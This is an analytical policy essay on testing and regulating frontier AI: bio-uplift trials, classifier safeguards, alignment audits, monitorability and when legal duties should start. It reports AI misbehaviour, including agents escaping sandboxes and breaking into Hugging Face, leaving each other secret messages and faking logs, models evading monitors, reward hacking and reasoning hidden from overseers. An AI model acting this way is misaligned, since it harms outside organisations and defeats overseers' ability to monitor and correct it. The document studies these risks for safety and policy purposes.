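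The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Still, both trials used models of the same generation. Novices with models answered virology questions better than virologists in one trial, but mostly failed at laboratory work in the other, as did novices without models. Exam results are therefore a poor guide to how much a model helps a beginner in the laboratory. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, presumably because it is easier to copy a hand movement than to follow a description of one.

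Neither trial establishes what the models of late 2026 can do. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of the April 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, includes a virology trial in which people using the model as an agent scored 0.68 on average, compared with 0.27 in the control group.

Anthropic also runs exercises with experts, which bear on how much harm one success could do as well as how likely success is. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's results for Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the work participants did with the model would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the company's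 next level of biological risk, but objects that nobody outside the company knows what number would have reached that level. The objection is a good one, because a developer that picks the pass mark after seeing the score can justify almost any release. A duty to test should therefore include a duty to say beforehand which result would change the decision.

### What a failed test proves

A clear failure is the most reassuring result a capability test can give. If a model can't write a working exploit however hard skilled testers push it, a criminal can't get one from it, and the model can't use one on its own initiative. The result therefore addresses both misuse and the model acting on its own, though only for that particular harm. Safety researchers call this an argument from inability. Companies use a partial form of it to justify lighter safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Claude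 Sonnet 5, for example, says the model is much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5 and so has safeguards like those of some older models.

The argument depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance. This takes skill and money, and a model that failed for one team may succeed for another. Both trials show signs of weak elicitation. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat the novices using them, for example by 61% to 42% on a set of laboratory questions called LAB-Bench. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

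Clumsy testing is a fair guide to what a novice criminal, who would be just as clumsy, could do with a model, but not to what a government laboratory could do after stealing it, or what the model could do by itself, without needing a human to prompt it well. For those cases, testers should switch off the model's refusals, give it good tools, report how much effort they made and leave a margin for someone more skilled. Success then proves the model has the ability, and the harder the testers tried, the more strongly failure suggests it doesn't. Even so, a model could fail on purpose, and whether it would depends on its tendencies rather than its abilities.

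Models also outgrow the tests. According to *Section 2*, Mythos Preview scored 57% on the virology test against an expert baseline of 22%, and several models scored between 79% and 100% on longer virology tasks. A test that every new model passes cannot show that any of them is safe, or which is more dangerous. Evaluators can write harder questions or run more trials with people, but trials are slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, after developers had released stronger models.

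Zhang and colleagues have a simpler answer, which is to put the burden of proof on developers. They argue that developers should either show that a model doesn't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or put much stronger safeguards on it before wide release. A saturated test is still useful under that rule, because the developer can no longer claim that the model lacks the capability and has to show that its safeguards work.

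### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic is already in that position. It concluded in its system card for Mythos 5 that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Its solution is to offer the same underlying model in two forms, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want the model for beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

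The two products share the same training, so they fall on the same side of any compute threshold and would do equally well on a test of the bare model. Their misuse risks differ only because of who can use which abilities. A law based only on whether a model's training exceeded 10^26 operations would treat them the same.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safeguards on Fable 5, an earlier version. Training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check users' requests and the model's outputs, and block anything that looks harmful. Staff also search past use for patterns of abuse. When a classifier blocks a request, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, takes over. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, so that someone who tricks them into allowing slightly more than they should will usually still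 get only harmless material.

Keeping that margin means blocking many legitimate requests. Suppose a million requests a day concern computer security, and 100 of them are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly stops 2% of the others will block 99 malicious requests and about 20,000 legitimate ones. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such mistakes, while still barring work in areas like virology and toxicology. The safeguards changed while the model's training compute stayed the same, so an assessment made at release can soon be out of date.

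Identity checks avoid part of this trade-off because they are based on the person instead of the request. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask the same question, but only the researcher can show an employer and a project. Staged access also depends on who the user is, with trusted users getting access before others. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 first to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Neither measure stops a dishonest approved user or someone who steals an approved user's account.

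The version tested also affects the result. According to the Mythos 5 system card, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests because its classifiers keep routing the work to Opus 4.8. An evaluator who tested only Fable would learn how well the classifiers work, but not what a thief would gain from the weights. Testing only Mythos would give the evaluator a good idea of the model's ability but little information about the risk from ordinary customers. A legal duty to test should therefore cover the model both with and without its safeguards.

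The US government intervened over a model's safeguards in June 2026, after Amazon researchers found prompts that got Anthropic's Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. On June 12, three days after the model's release, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that all the models it tested could write the same exploit. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks legitimate programming work more often.

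Anthropic concedes that it is probably impossible to protect a model against every such trick, or jailbreak. It has proposed that companies grade jailbreaks by how far they take the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they unlock, how easily somebody can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion, because the user gained nothing that other models did not already offer. Comparing a model with existing tools is a sensible way to judge misuse, because it shows what difference the model makes. But the reassuring comparison came from the developer, and an outside evaluator could usefully repeat it.

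Other evidence on safeguards is less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with access to models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. This shows that the safeguards of mid-2025 let through a great deal of biological information with dangerous uses. It doesn't show that nine in ten people could have got instructions for a weapon, because the participants were answering test questions, many of which an honest student might ask. The paper also suggests that plausible but wrong answers may hinder a determined attacker more than refusals do, because an attacker who is refused knows to try elsewhere. But deliberately giving wrong answers would be hard to defend in a product that scientists rely on.

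### Stolen weights and published ones

Anyone who steals a model's weights can remove all these safeguards. Anthropic's legislative framework would therefore require developers above 10^25 operations, if they also have large revenues or research budgets, to protect the whole development environment against outsiders and their own staff. They would have to hire or assign people to try to break in, and tell the government what kinds of weakness these attempts revealed and whether the company had fixed them. They would also have to report distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. Securing the weights doesn't prevent distillation, because the rival only needs to query the model many times.

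A company that publishes its model's weights chooses to give up control over access, but it can still try to remove the dangerous ability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data before the open release. Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained on the unfiltered data. On its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

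Filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over its predecessor. Hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted the model to have. K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. Filtering may work better for knowledge that few other tasks need, such as how to handle a particular pathogen, but the Kimi result gives no evidence either way.

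Open weights raise the hardest objection to making safeguards a legal duty. If anyone can download a capable model, carefully controlling a similar closed one achieves little, and nobody can recall the download. Moonshot's figures even suggest that releasing K3.1 Pro gave attackers nothing new, since DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. But if each release is judged only by what it adds, every company can make this argument by pointing to the previous release, while the tools available to attackers keep improving.

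Safeguards on closed models still matter for as long as those models are ahead. Moonshot itself rates K3.1 Pro below the best closed models at exploiting flaws, and a lead of some months gives defenders time to fix them. The safeguards delay the spread of an ability but do not prevent it. The developer of an open model needs to make its safety case before publication, because it cannot tighten a classifier or close an account afterwards. Almost the only argument available to it is that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and that argument has to allow for whatever users might add by further training.

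### Once the model can do harm

Showing that a model lacks an ability can address concerns about both misuse and misalignment only if both involve that ability. A model too weak to design a pathogen might still be good at hiding its actions from the people who supervise it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats such covert capabilities separately. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong ones, and makes further claims about how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether the company's defences would limit the harm.

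When a model clearly has a dangerous ability, misuse by people and misbehaviour by the model itself require different evidence. Suppose a hospital with a verified account uses Mythos to look for flaws in its own network. The identity check addresses misuse about as well as it can, but it doesn't show whether the model will stay within the hospital's network or report honestly on what it did there. The developer's own engineers, who use the model with fewer restrictions than any customer, may be trustworthy too, but that doesn't show how the model will behave either.

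Some safeguards help with both dangers. Classifiers can check a model's own actions as well as its users' requests, and Anthropic's report lists blocking classifiers among its defences for internal use. Removing an ability also helps with both, to the extent that the removal works. In August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and went online to find a benchmark's answers. A model with weaker hacking skills might not have managed that. But no malicious user had asked K3 to escape, so even a perfect check on its users' identities and intentions would have found nothing wrong.

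## What would an alignment audit have to show?

Predicting Kimi K3's escape would have required knowing what the model tended to do when nobody had asked it to misbehave. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) distinguish capability evaluations, which establish whether a model could cause extreme harm, from alignment evaluations, which establish whether it has a propensity to. They expected alignment to be harder to test, because a model has to behave well in a huge variety of situations and testers can try only some of them.

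### Capability, tendency and opportunity

For a model to do harm of its own accord, it needs an opportunity, a tendency to take it and the ability to succeed. As with misuse, the risk is roughly a product:

harmful acts = opportunities × chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose a company's coding agents run a million sessions a day in which they could tamper with the software that monitors them. The model tries this once in 100,000 sessions and succeeds half the time, which makes ten attempts and five successes a day. A capability test, in which the tester tells the model to tamper, would find the 50% success rate but not how often the model tries unprompted.

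Watching ordinary sessions would not help much either. This model would have a 99% chance of making no attempt in 1,000 test sessions. As a rule of thumb, n clean trials rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n. A thousand clean sessions are therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 attempts a day. Auditors can improve their odds of seeing bad behaviour by testing situations where it is most likely, which Shevlane and colleagues call targeting, but the rate they find is then not the rate in normal use.

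Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) show how easily one can mistake ability for tendency. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out of the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% measures ability, since AISI had told the model to escape. A version of Mythos without its safeguards also refused to try in 64% of its runs. That is some evidence about tendency, but a model that refuses an order to escape might still escape when doing so would help it finish a task.

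A model's tendencies matter less if it can't evade oversight. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* makes this argument for the Gemini models of its time. AISI's results suggest that developers will find it harder to argue that the newest models can't evade oversight, so the case for safety will depend more on those models' tendencies.

### What auditors examine

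The usual method is to stage an opportunity to misbehave and see whether the model takes it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes audits in which one AI model investigated another for up to 60 turns, simulating every tool and service the second model used. The investigating model could also go back and try a different approach. The 16 scenarios covered four behaviours that would make loss of control more likely. Another model scored each audit from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more meant the tested model had at least attempted a clear violation.

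*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes staged tests in which frontier models working as agents sabotaged code and assisted fraud. But a model may notice that its surroundings are fake. For *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Google DeepMind researchers therefore set coding tasks in the company's real alignment-research software and planted no weaknesses. The tasks themselves gave the model chances to do things an aligned model would have no reason to do, such as tamper with the monitor that reads its reasoning.

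Auditors can also inspect a model's training. If a training exercise gives full marks to a program that cheats on a test, the model may learn to cheat. METR, an independent evaluator, reports in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic scanned the exercises behind Claude Opus 4.6 for ones that rewarded seeking power. The scan failed on 4% of the exercises, so staff did a basic check that these looked no worse than the rest. Later in 2026, Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of what its training data was teaching its models, according to the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*. In December, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by researchers from four organisations, introduced a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Inspecting the training shows what a model might have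 learned, but auditors need other evidence to find out whether it did.

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes between reading a prompt and answering. A sparse autoencoder, for example, separates these numbers into patterns that people can try to label. In steering, researchers change the numbers to see how the answer changes. These tools could in principle catch a model that gives innocent answers for bad reasons.

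Logs of real use are good evidence about common misbehaviour, including kinds that no tester thought to stage. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind researchers ran automatic graders over models' reasoning and answers to 50,000 anonymised user prompts, and warned that many of the resulting flags were probably false. Logs are little help with a rare catastrophe, because they might show no sign of it until it happens.

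### Can auditors find a hidden aim?

A good way to test whether an audit can find a hidden objective is to train a model to have one, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They first taught it about a series of invented errors, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors it had only been taught about, so it had learned something broader than the specific behaviours it was trained on.

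Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the aim, using interpretability, trick prompts and searches of the data. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the aim. An outside evaluator with only a customer's access is in much the same position. One team's failure is weak evidence, though, and because that team lacked both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

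In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They made four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses after each attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

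| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from a standard set of automated behavioural tests | 30.9% |
| Many varied openings for the model's own answer, which it had to continue | 51.6% |
| Many prompts that made the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
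| Many passages of plain text for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |

The best three tools don't need access to the model's weights, which seems encouraging for outside evaluators. Evaluators would still need special access from the developer, though, because customers can't use any of these tools through an ordinary chat window. The investigator might have scored higher if it could also have searched the training data, which none of the tools allowed.

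Success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. When they trained the model on documents describing it, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. When they trained it on examples of the behaviour and then strongly discouraged confession, the best tools lost most of their advantage. Nobody knows which case a naturally misaligned model would resemble. Taylor, an AISI researcher, takes the fairly optimistic view that auditors can usually find a hidden goal today if the model is aware of it, but thinks problems the model is unaware of are usually much harder to catch.

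A low detection rate limits what a clean audit can prove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden aim, and audits never raise false alarms. If an audit would find such an aim 58% of the time, the chance is still about 4.5% after a clean result. If it would find the aim 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.6%. So an auditor who reports finding nothing should also report how often the same methods found deliberately planted problems. Anthropic's pilot risk report (2025) included trials of this kind among its checks on whether deception could have distorted its findings.

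### How developers and METR judge a model in 2026

Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 covers eight ways the model could act on its own to set up a later catastrophe. They include deliberately doing poor safety research, hiding back doors in code, corrupting the training data of future models and copying itself outside the company. METR read an unredacted version, asked the company more than two dozen questions and judged each of four general claims.

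| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict |
|---|---|
| Models trained by its current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent, misaligned goals | Agree |
| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain |
| The model's limits make it very hard for it to take ambitious harmful actions under existing security and monitoring | Agree |

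The value of the second claim depends on the third, because a search that finds nothing is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden what the searchers were looking for. METR expected that Opus 4.6 could recognise the artificial test scenarios. It also pointed to mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and thought other, possibly worse, behaviour might remain undetected.

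METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It admitted that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This reasoning is sensible, but such evidence isn't available before a model's release.

The review also found that Anthropic never specified what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would count as a sign of dangerous goals, which left it free to set the standard after seeing the results.

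Private access gave METR information that readers of the public report could not have had, which eased one of its concerns and raised another. METR had considered the public evidence on whether training rewarded power-seeking to be a significant weakness, but downgraded this to a minor issue after Anthropic shared more of its results. It also learned that one of Anthropic's sabotage experiments had methodological problems, which made it suspect that others contained uncaught errors.

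In another review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its view that the risk was very low. Anthropic was not obliged to ask for either review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that by the time of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the trust that helps govern the company had the authority to request a review but had not used it.

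### Evidence that is losing its value

More capable models are more likely to recognise a test, and when a model does, its good behaviour may show only how it acts when it thinks it is being checked. Apollo Research (2026), another independent evaluator, expects this problem to become harder to detect, because more capable models will also be better at hiding that they have recognised a test. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a report based on interviews with 25 experts, finds that the problem already threatens the validity of some alignment audits. The experts disagreed about whether bad behaviour in staged scenarios is meaningful evidence of misalignment.

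Auditors have relied heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they answer, since it often reveals that a model is cheating or suspects it is being tested. This method depends on the model needing to write its reasoning down. According to 凤凰网's report on the AISI study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best among models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than the team had anticipated.

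Developers can also destroy this evidence by accident. In a small training run at Google, unconnected to any production model, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, that share stayed about the same, so the penalty was probably the cause.

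If those signs track the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it mentioned in its written reasoning fell from 89 to 80, while the number it left out rose from 11 to 46. An auditor who relied on the written reasoning would have seen a slight fall in shortcuts, although the total had risen.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers similarly report that light pressure on the reasoning made agents behave better, but heavy pressure taught them to hide their intentions and keep cheating.

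This makes reported improvements harder to interpret. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported on December 6 that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The improvement may well be real, but it is much more convincing if the evaluators looked for cheating in the finished work as well as in the model's account of that work.

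Interpretability would be the natural replacement, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. According to Taylor's report, developers are starting to use simple interpretability tools in some products, but the more advanced ones are still experimental and too immature for most safety-critical purposes. Sheshadri and colleagues' results fit that assessment. Interpretability tools helped with the easier cases, made almost no difference when the researchers had planted the behaviour through examples, and did worse overall than the best prompting tools.

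### Does an audit assume that models have goals?

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes its audits as measuring "propensity rather than capability", meaning how often a model takes an available chance to weaken a control over itself in an invented scenario. Auditors can count such cases without deciding whether the model wants anything, just as engineers can measure how often a car's brakes fail. People who accept tests for dangerous abilities but find it absurd to look for a computer program's secret aims can therefore still accept much of what auditors do.

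It is hard to predict what the model will do in situations that nobody tested. Suppose a coding model rewrites its own tests in 5% of tasks so that faulty programs pass. It might have picked up a narrow habit from bad examples in its training data, or training might have taught it to get a high score by whatever means work. The audit records the same 5% in both cases, but only the second gives us a particular reason to expect that the model might also interfere with a monitor if that would raise its score.

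The experiment by Marks and colleagues supports looking for the broader explanation. An auditor who had identified the model's aim could have predicted the tricks it had only read about, which a list of the tricks it learned in training would have missed. The researchers deliberately gave the model that aim, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything similar. METR rightly treats the cheating it saw in Opus 4.6 as weak evidence of some misaligned goals and not a strong sign of coherent ones.

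Shevlane and colleagues include goal-directedness among the properties to evaluate, and ask whether a model is more goal-directed than its developer intended. That seems the right approach. An auditor can then treat a goal as a hypothesis about the model's behaviour and check it by predicting what the model will do in new tests. If the predictions are no better than those from a list of the model's habits, the auditor can drop the hypothesis.

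Alignment audits should also look for more than coherent secret goals. Kimi K3's escape in search of a benchmark's answers looks more like pursuing a task too aggressively than carrying out a hidden plan. A legal definition of an alignment audit should therefore refer to behaviour, such as deceiving overseers or exceeding authorised access, and let auditors use whichever theory best predicts it.

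### Could the law require an audit?

Shevlane and colleagues recommended in 2023 that governments mandate external audits both of highly capable models and of their developers' risk assessments. The case for requiring audits has become stronger since then. California, New York and Illinois require a developer to report certain cases in which a model deceives it or escapes its control, but no state requires anyone to search for the tendencies that lead to such cases. METR's reviews show that outsiders can find weaknesses that a developer's own staff had left in its argument. While these reviews remain voluntary, a company can skip one whenever it expects an unwelcome finding.

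The main objection is that nobody knows what passing an audit would mean. Auditors have no agreed set of tests, and the best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment missed more than two in five planted behaviours. An official pass could persuade customers and politicians that a model is safe when the audit was too weak to find the problem. AISI, which has more experience of testing frontier models than most governments, is also cautious. It says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements, and wants to help develop good practice that could later inform formal standards.

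A pass mark would also give developers a reason to train for the audit. Shevlane and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only during official tests. They worry that even honest developers who repeatedly discard models that fail could end up selecting training methods that produce deceptive models. Keeping some tests secret would help prevent deliberate cheating but would do little to prevent this unintended selection.

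These are good arguments against requiring developers to pass an audit, but much weaker arguments against requiring them to undergo one. A law could require a large developer to give an independent evaluator the training data, logs of internal use, answers from staff and more access to the model than customers get. The evaluator would have to publish its judgement, including any disagreement with the developer, and show how well its methods detect deliberately planted problems. The developer would have to state in advance which findings would change its plans. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists the validity of evaluations among the things a company's own auditors could check, and an outside evaluator could check it too.

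The drawbacks are that suitable evaluators are scarce, access to training data and weights creates another route for theft, and a requirement fixed in detail would soon be out of date. There is also the question of whether evaluators should themselves need a licence. But with an audit, a regulator would at least learn how good the evidence is, which it can't learn from a developer's summary.

The law would have to treat clear evidence that a model sabotages its overseers as a strong reason to restrict it, but a clean audit as only a weak reason to trust it, given current detection rates. Developers should be penalised for hiding a finding or failing to act on it. If the finding itself led to a fine, the easiest response would be to train the model until its reasoning no longer mentioned the problem.

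## Should duties begin at training, internal use or release?

When a duty starts matters almost as much as what it requires. An alignment audit is most useful before a model starts working on the company's software, while a filter on customers' requests has no effect until customers can use the model.

California counts a company as a frontier developer once it has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, according to definitions published by the California Department of Technology. But some of the company's main duties don't apply until release. For example, the law firm Morrison Foerster explains that the transparency report is due before or when the company releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one.

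### From the first training run to everyday use

| Stage | New danger at this stage | Duties that can work by then |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | None yet from the model | Notice to the regulator; plans for security and containment |
| During training | Theft of a partly trained model; agents acting outside their exercises | Protection of the weights; monitoring; tests at intervals |
| First internal use | Sabotage or deception by the model; misuse by staff | Capability tests without safeguards; alignment audits; logs and limits on access |
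| Release | Misuse by customers or, with open weights, by anyone | Tests of the safeguards; identity checks; a public report |
| After release | New jailbreaks, tools and uses | Repeated tests; periodic reports |

Outsiders can misuse a model only if the developer gives them access or they steal it. Most precautions against them can therefore wait until release, but security has to start during training, as soon as the developer has saved a version worth stealing.

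A misaligned model can do harm before its developer releases it. Developers train many models as agents, which run code and use software tools, so a model can start doing things its developer didn't intend before training is over. Internal use gives it more opportunities. Suppose again that a company's agents run a million sessions a day and tamper with their monitors in one of every 100,000. If the company uses the model internally for four months before releasing it, the agents will tamper with their monitors about 1,200 times before any duty tied to release applies.

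An employee could misuse a model before its release, and may have access to a version without the safeguards customers get. Logs, access limits and approval by a second person guard against dishonest staff as well as a misaligned model, so both risks are reasons for duties to begin before release. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect developers to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public gets. They think the gap between the best internal and public models may grow.

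Safety testing can be dangerous because it may use a model without its refusals, which is riskier than the version customers will use. The developer therefore has to secure the test before the results show how much security it needs. OpenAI misjudged the security needed for such a test in the summer of 2026.

### What happened at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI (2026), the company reduced its models' refusals and left off the classifiers that guard its public products so that it could test the models' full hacking ability. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

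OpenAI's agents carried out about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, according to a briefing paper for a California Assembly hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left secret messages for each other. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack, Mission Local reported.

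Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. It knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model the agent ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI said on July 21 that the agent had run on its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable one that was not. A week later OpenAI added that the second was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It also reported that the models had got into four accounts on other online services during the incident.

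Other companies then disclosed similar events. Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations after a misconfigured test environment let them onto the internet. Meta also disclosed a breakout.

A duty that started at release would never have applied to OpenAI's prototype, however long the company used it. GPT-5.6 Sol had been released, but a report on the public version would not have described the one in the test, which had fewer safeguards. As with Kimi K3's escape, better checks on customers would not have helped either. OpenAI had asked the models to hack, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI said they were "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

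The incident is therefore good evidence for starting some duties before release. It is poorer evidence of how often ordinary products would do the same thing, because OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' restraints and given them a hacking task.

### Why California did not require a report

In July, Arnold and Llerena compared the hack with the four kinds of critical safety incident that California requires developers to report. Three of them (unauthorised access to the weights, loss of control and harm from a catastrophic risk) count only if they cause harm. The hack injured nobody and, as far as anyone knows, caused far less than the $1 billion in damage that would count as catastrophic. So none of the three applies, even if one thinks OpenAI plainly lost control of its models.

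The remaining kind of incident, deception, has three conditions, all of which must hold. First, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether it had, because nobody had yet established whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. The METR and Redwood report settled much of that in late August, when it described agents faking parts of their own activity logs, so this condition now looks easy to meet.

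The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, not to see whether the models would deceive it. Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met, which is the better reading of the law's wording.

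The last condition is that the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and they consider it the hardest to satisfy. The hack caused limited financial harm, and causing mass casualties would take several further steps. One can argue instead that agents able to break into a company unasked and falsify the record have shown the sort of ability that could one day cause a disaster. But a company deciding whether to report could easily defend the view that this condition was not met.

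The problem with this is that a developer must work out how much an event reveals about catastrophic risk before knowing whether to report it, although reports to the government are meant to help work that out. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, show advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, or reveal a security failure. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary.

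The state reached the same conclusion through simpler reasoning. Jonathan Snow of the governor's emergency office told the Assembly hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

### Was the compute threshold to blame?

Another explanation is that the law did not cover the models because they took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some remarks by officials and analysts support this. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that no frontier company met the law's "thresholds" when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. Brookings puts the threshold several orders of magnitude above current training runs.

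Brookings is almost certainly wrong about this. Epoch's estimates put Grok-3 well above the threshold by the middle of 2025. That October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts believed recent OpenAI models had crossed it too. The models that attacked Hugging Face came later, and California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's training compute. At least one of these models therefore probably exceeded 10^26 operations, although only OpenAI can give the figure.

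A report is due only if the model is above the compute threshold and the event fits one of the four categories. If California had set its threshold at 10^25 but kept the same categories, OpenAI would still have had nothing to report, on the emergency office's reading. If the state had kept the threshold at 10^26 but covered any break-in to another company's systems, OpenAI would have had to report the hack as long as one of the models was above the threshold. The categories are therefore enough to explain the gap, and the compute threshold probably didn't contribute to it.

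The word "threshold" may have added to the confusion, because Snow was talking about how serious an incident must be, not about training compute.

The state Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, with the first review due on January 1. It has to consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders could check this. The review could lead to a new compute threshold, but it does not cover the list of incidents.

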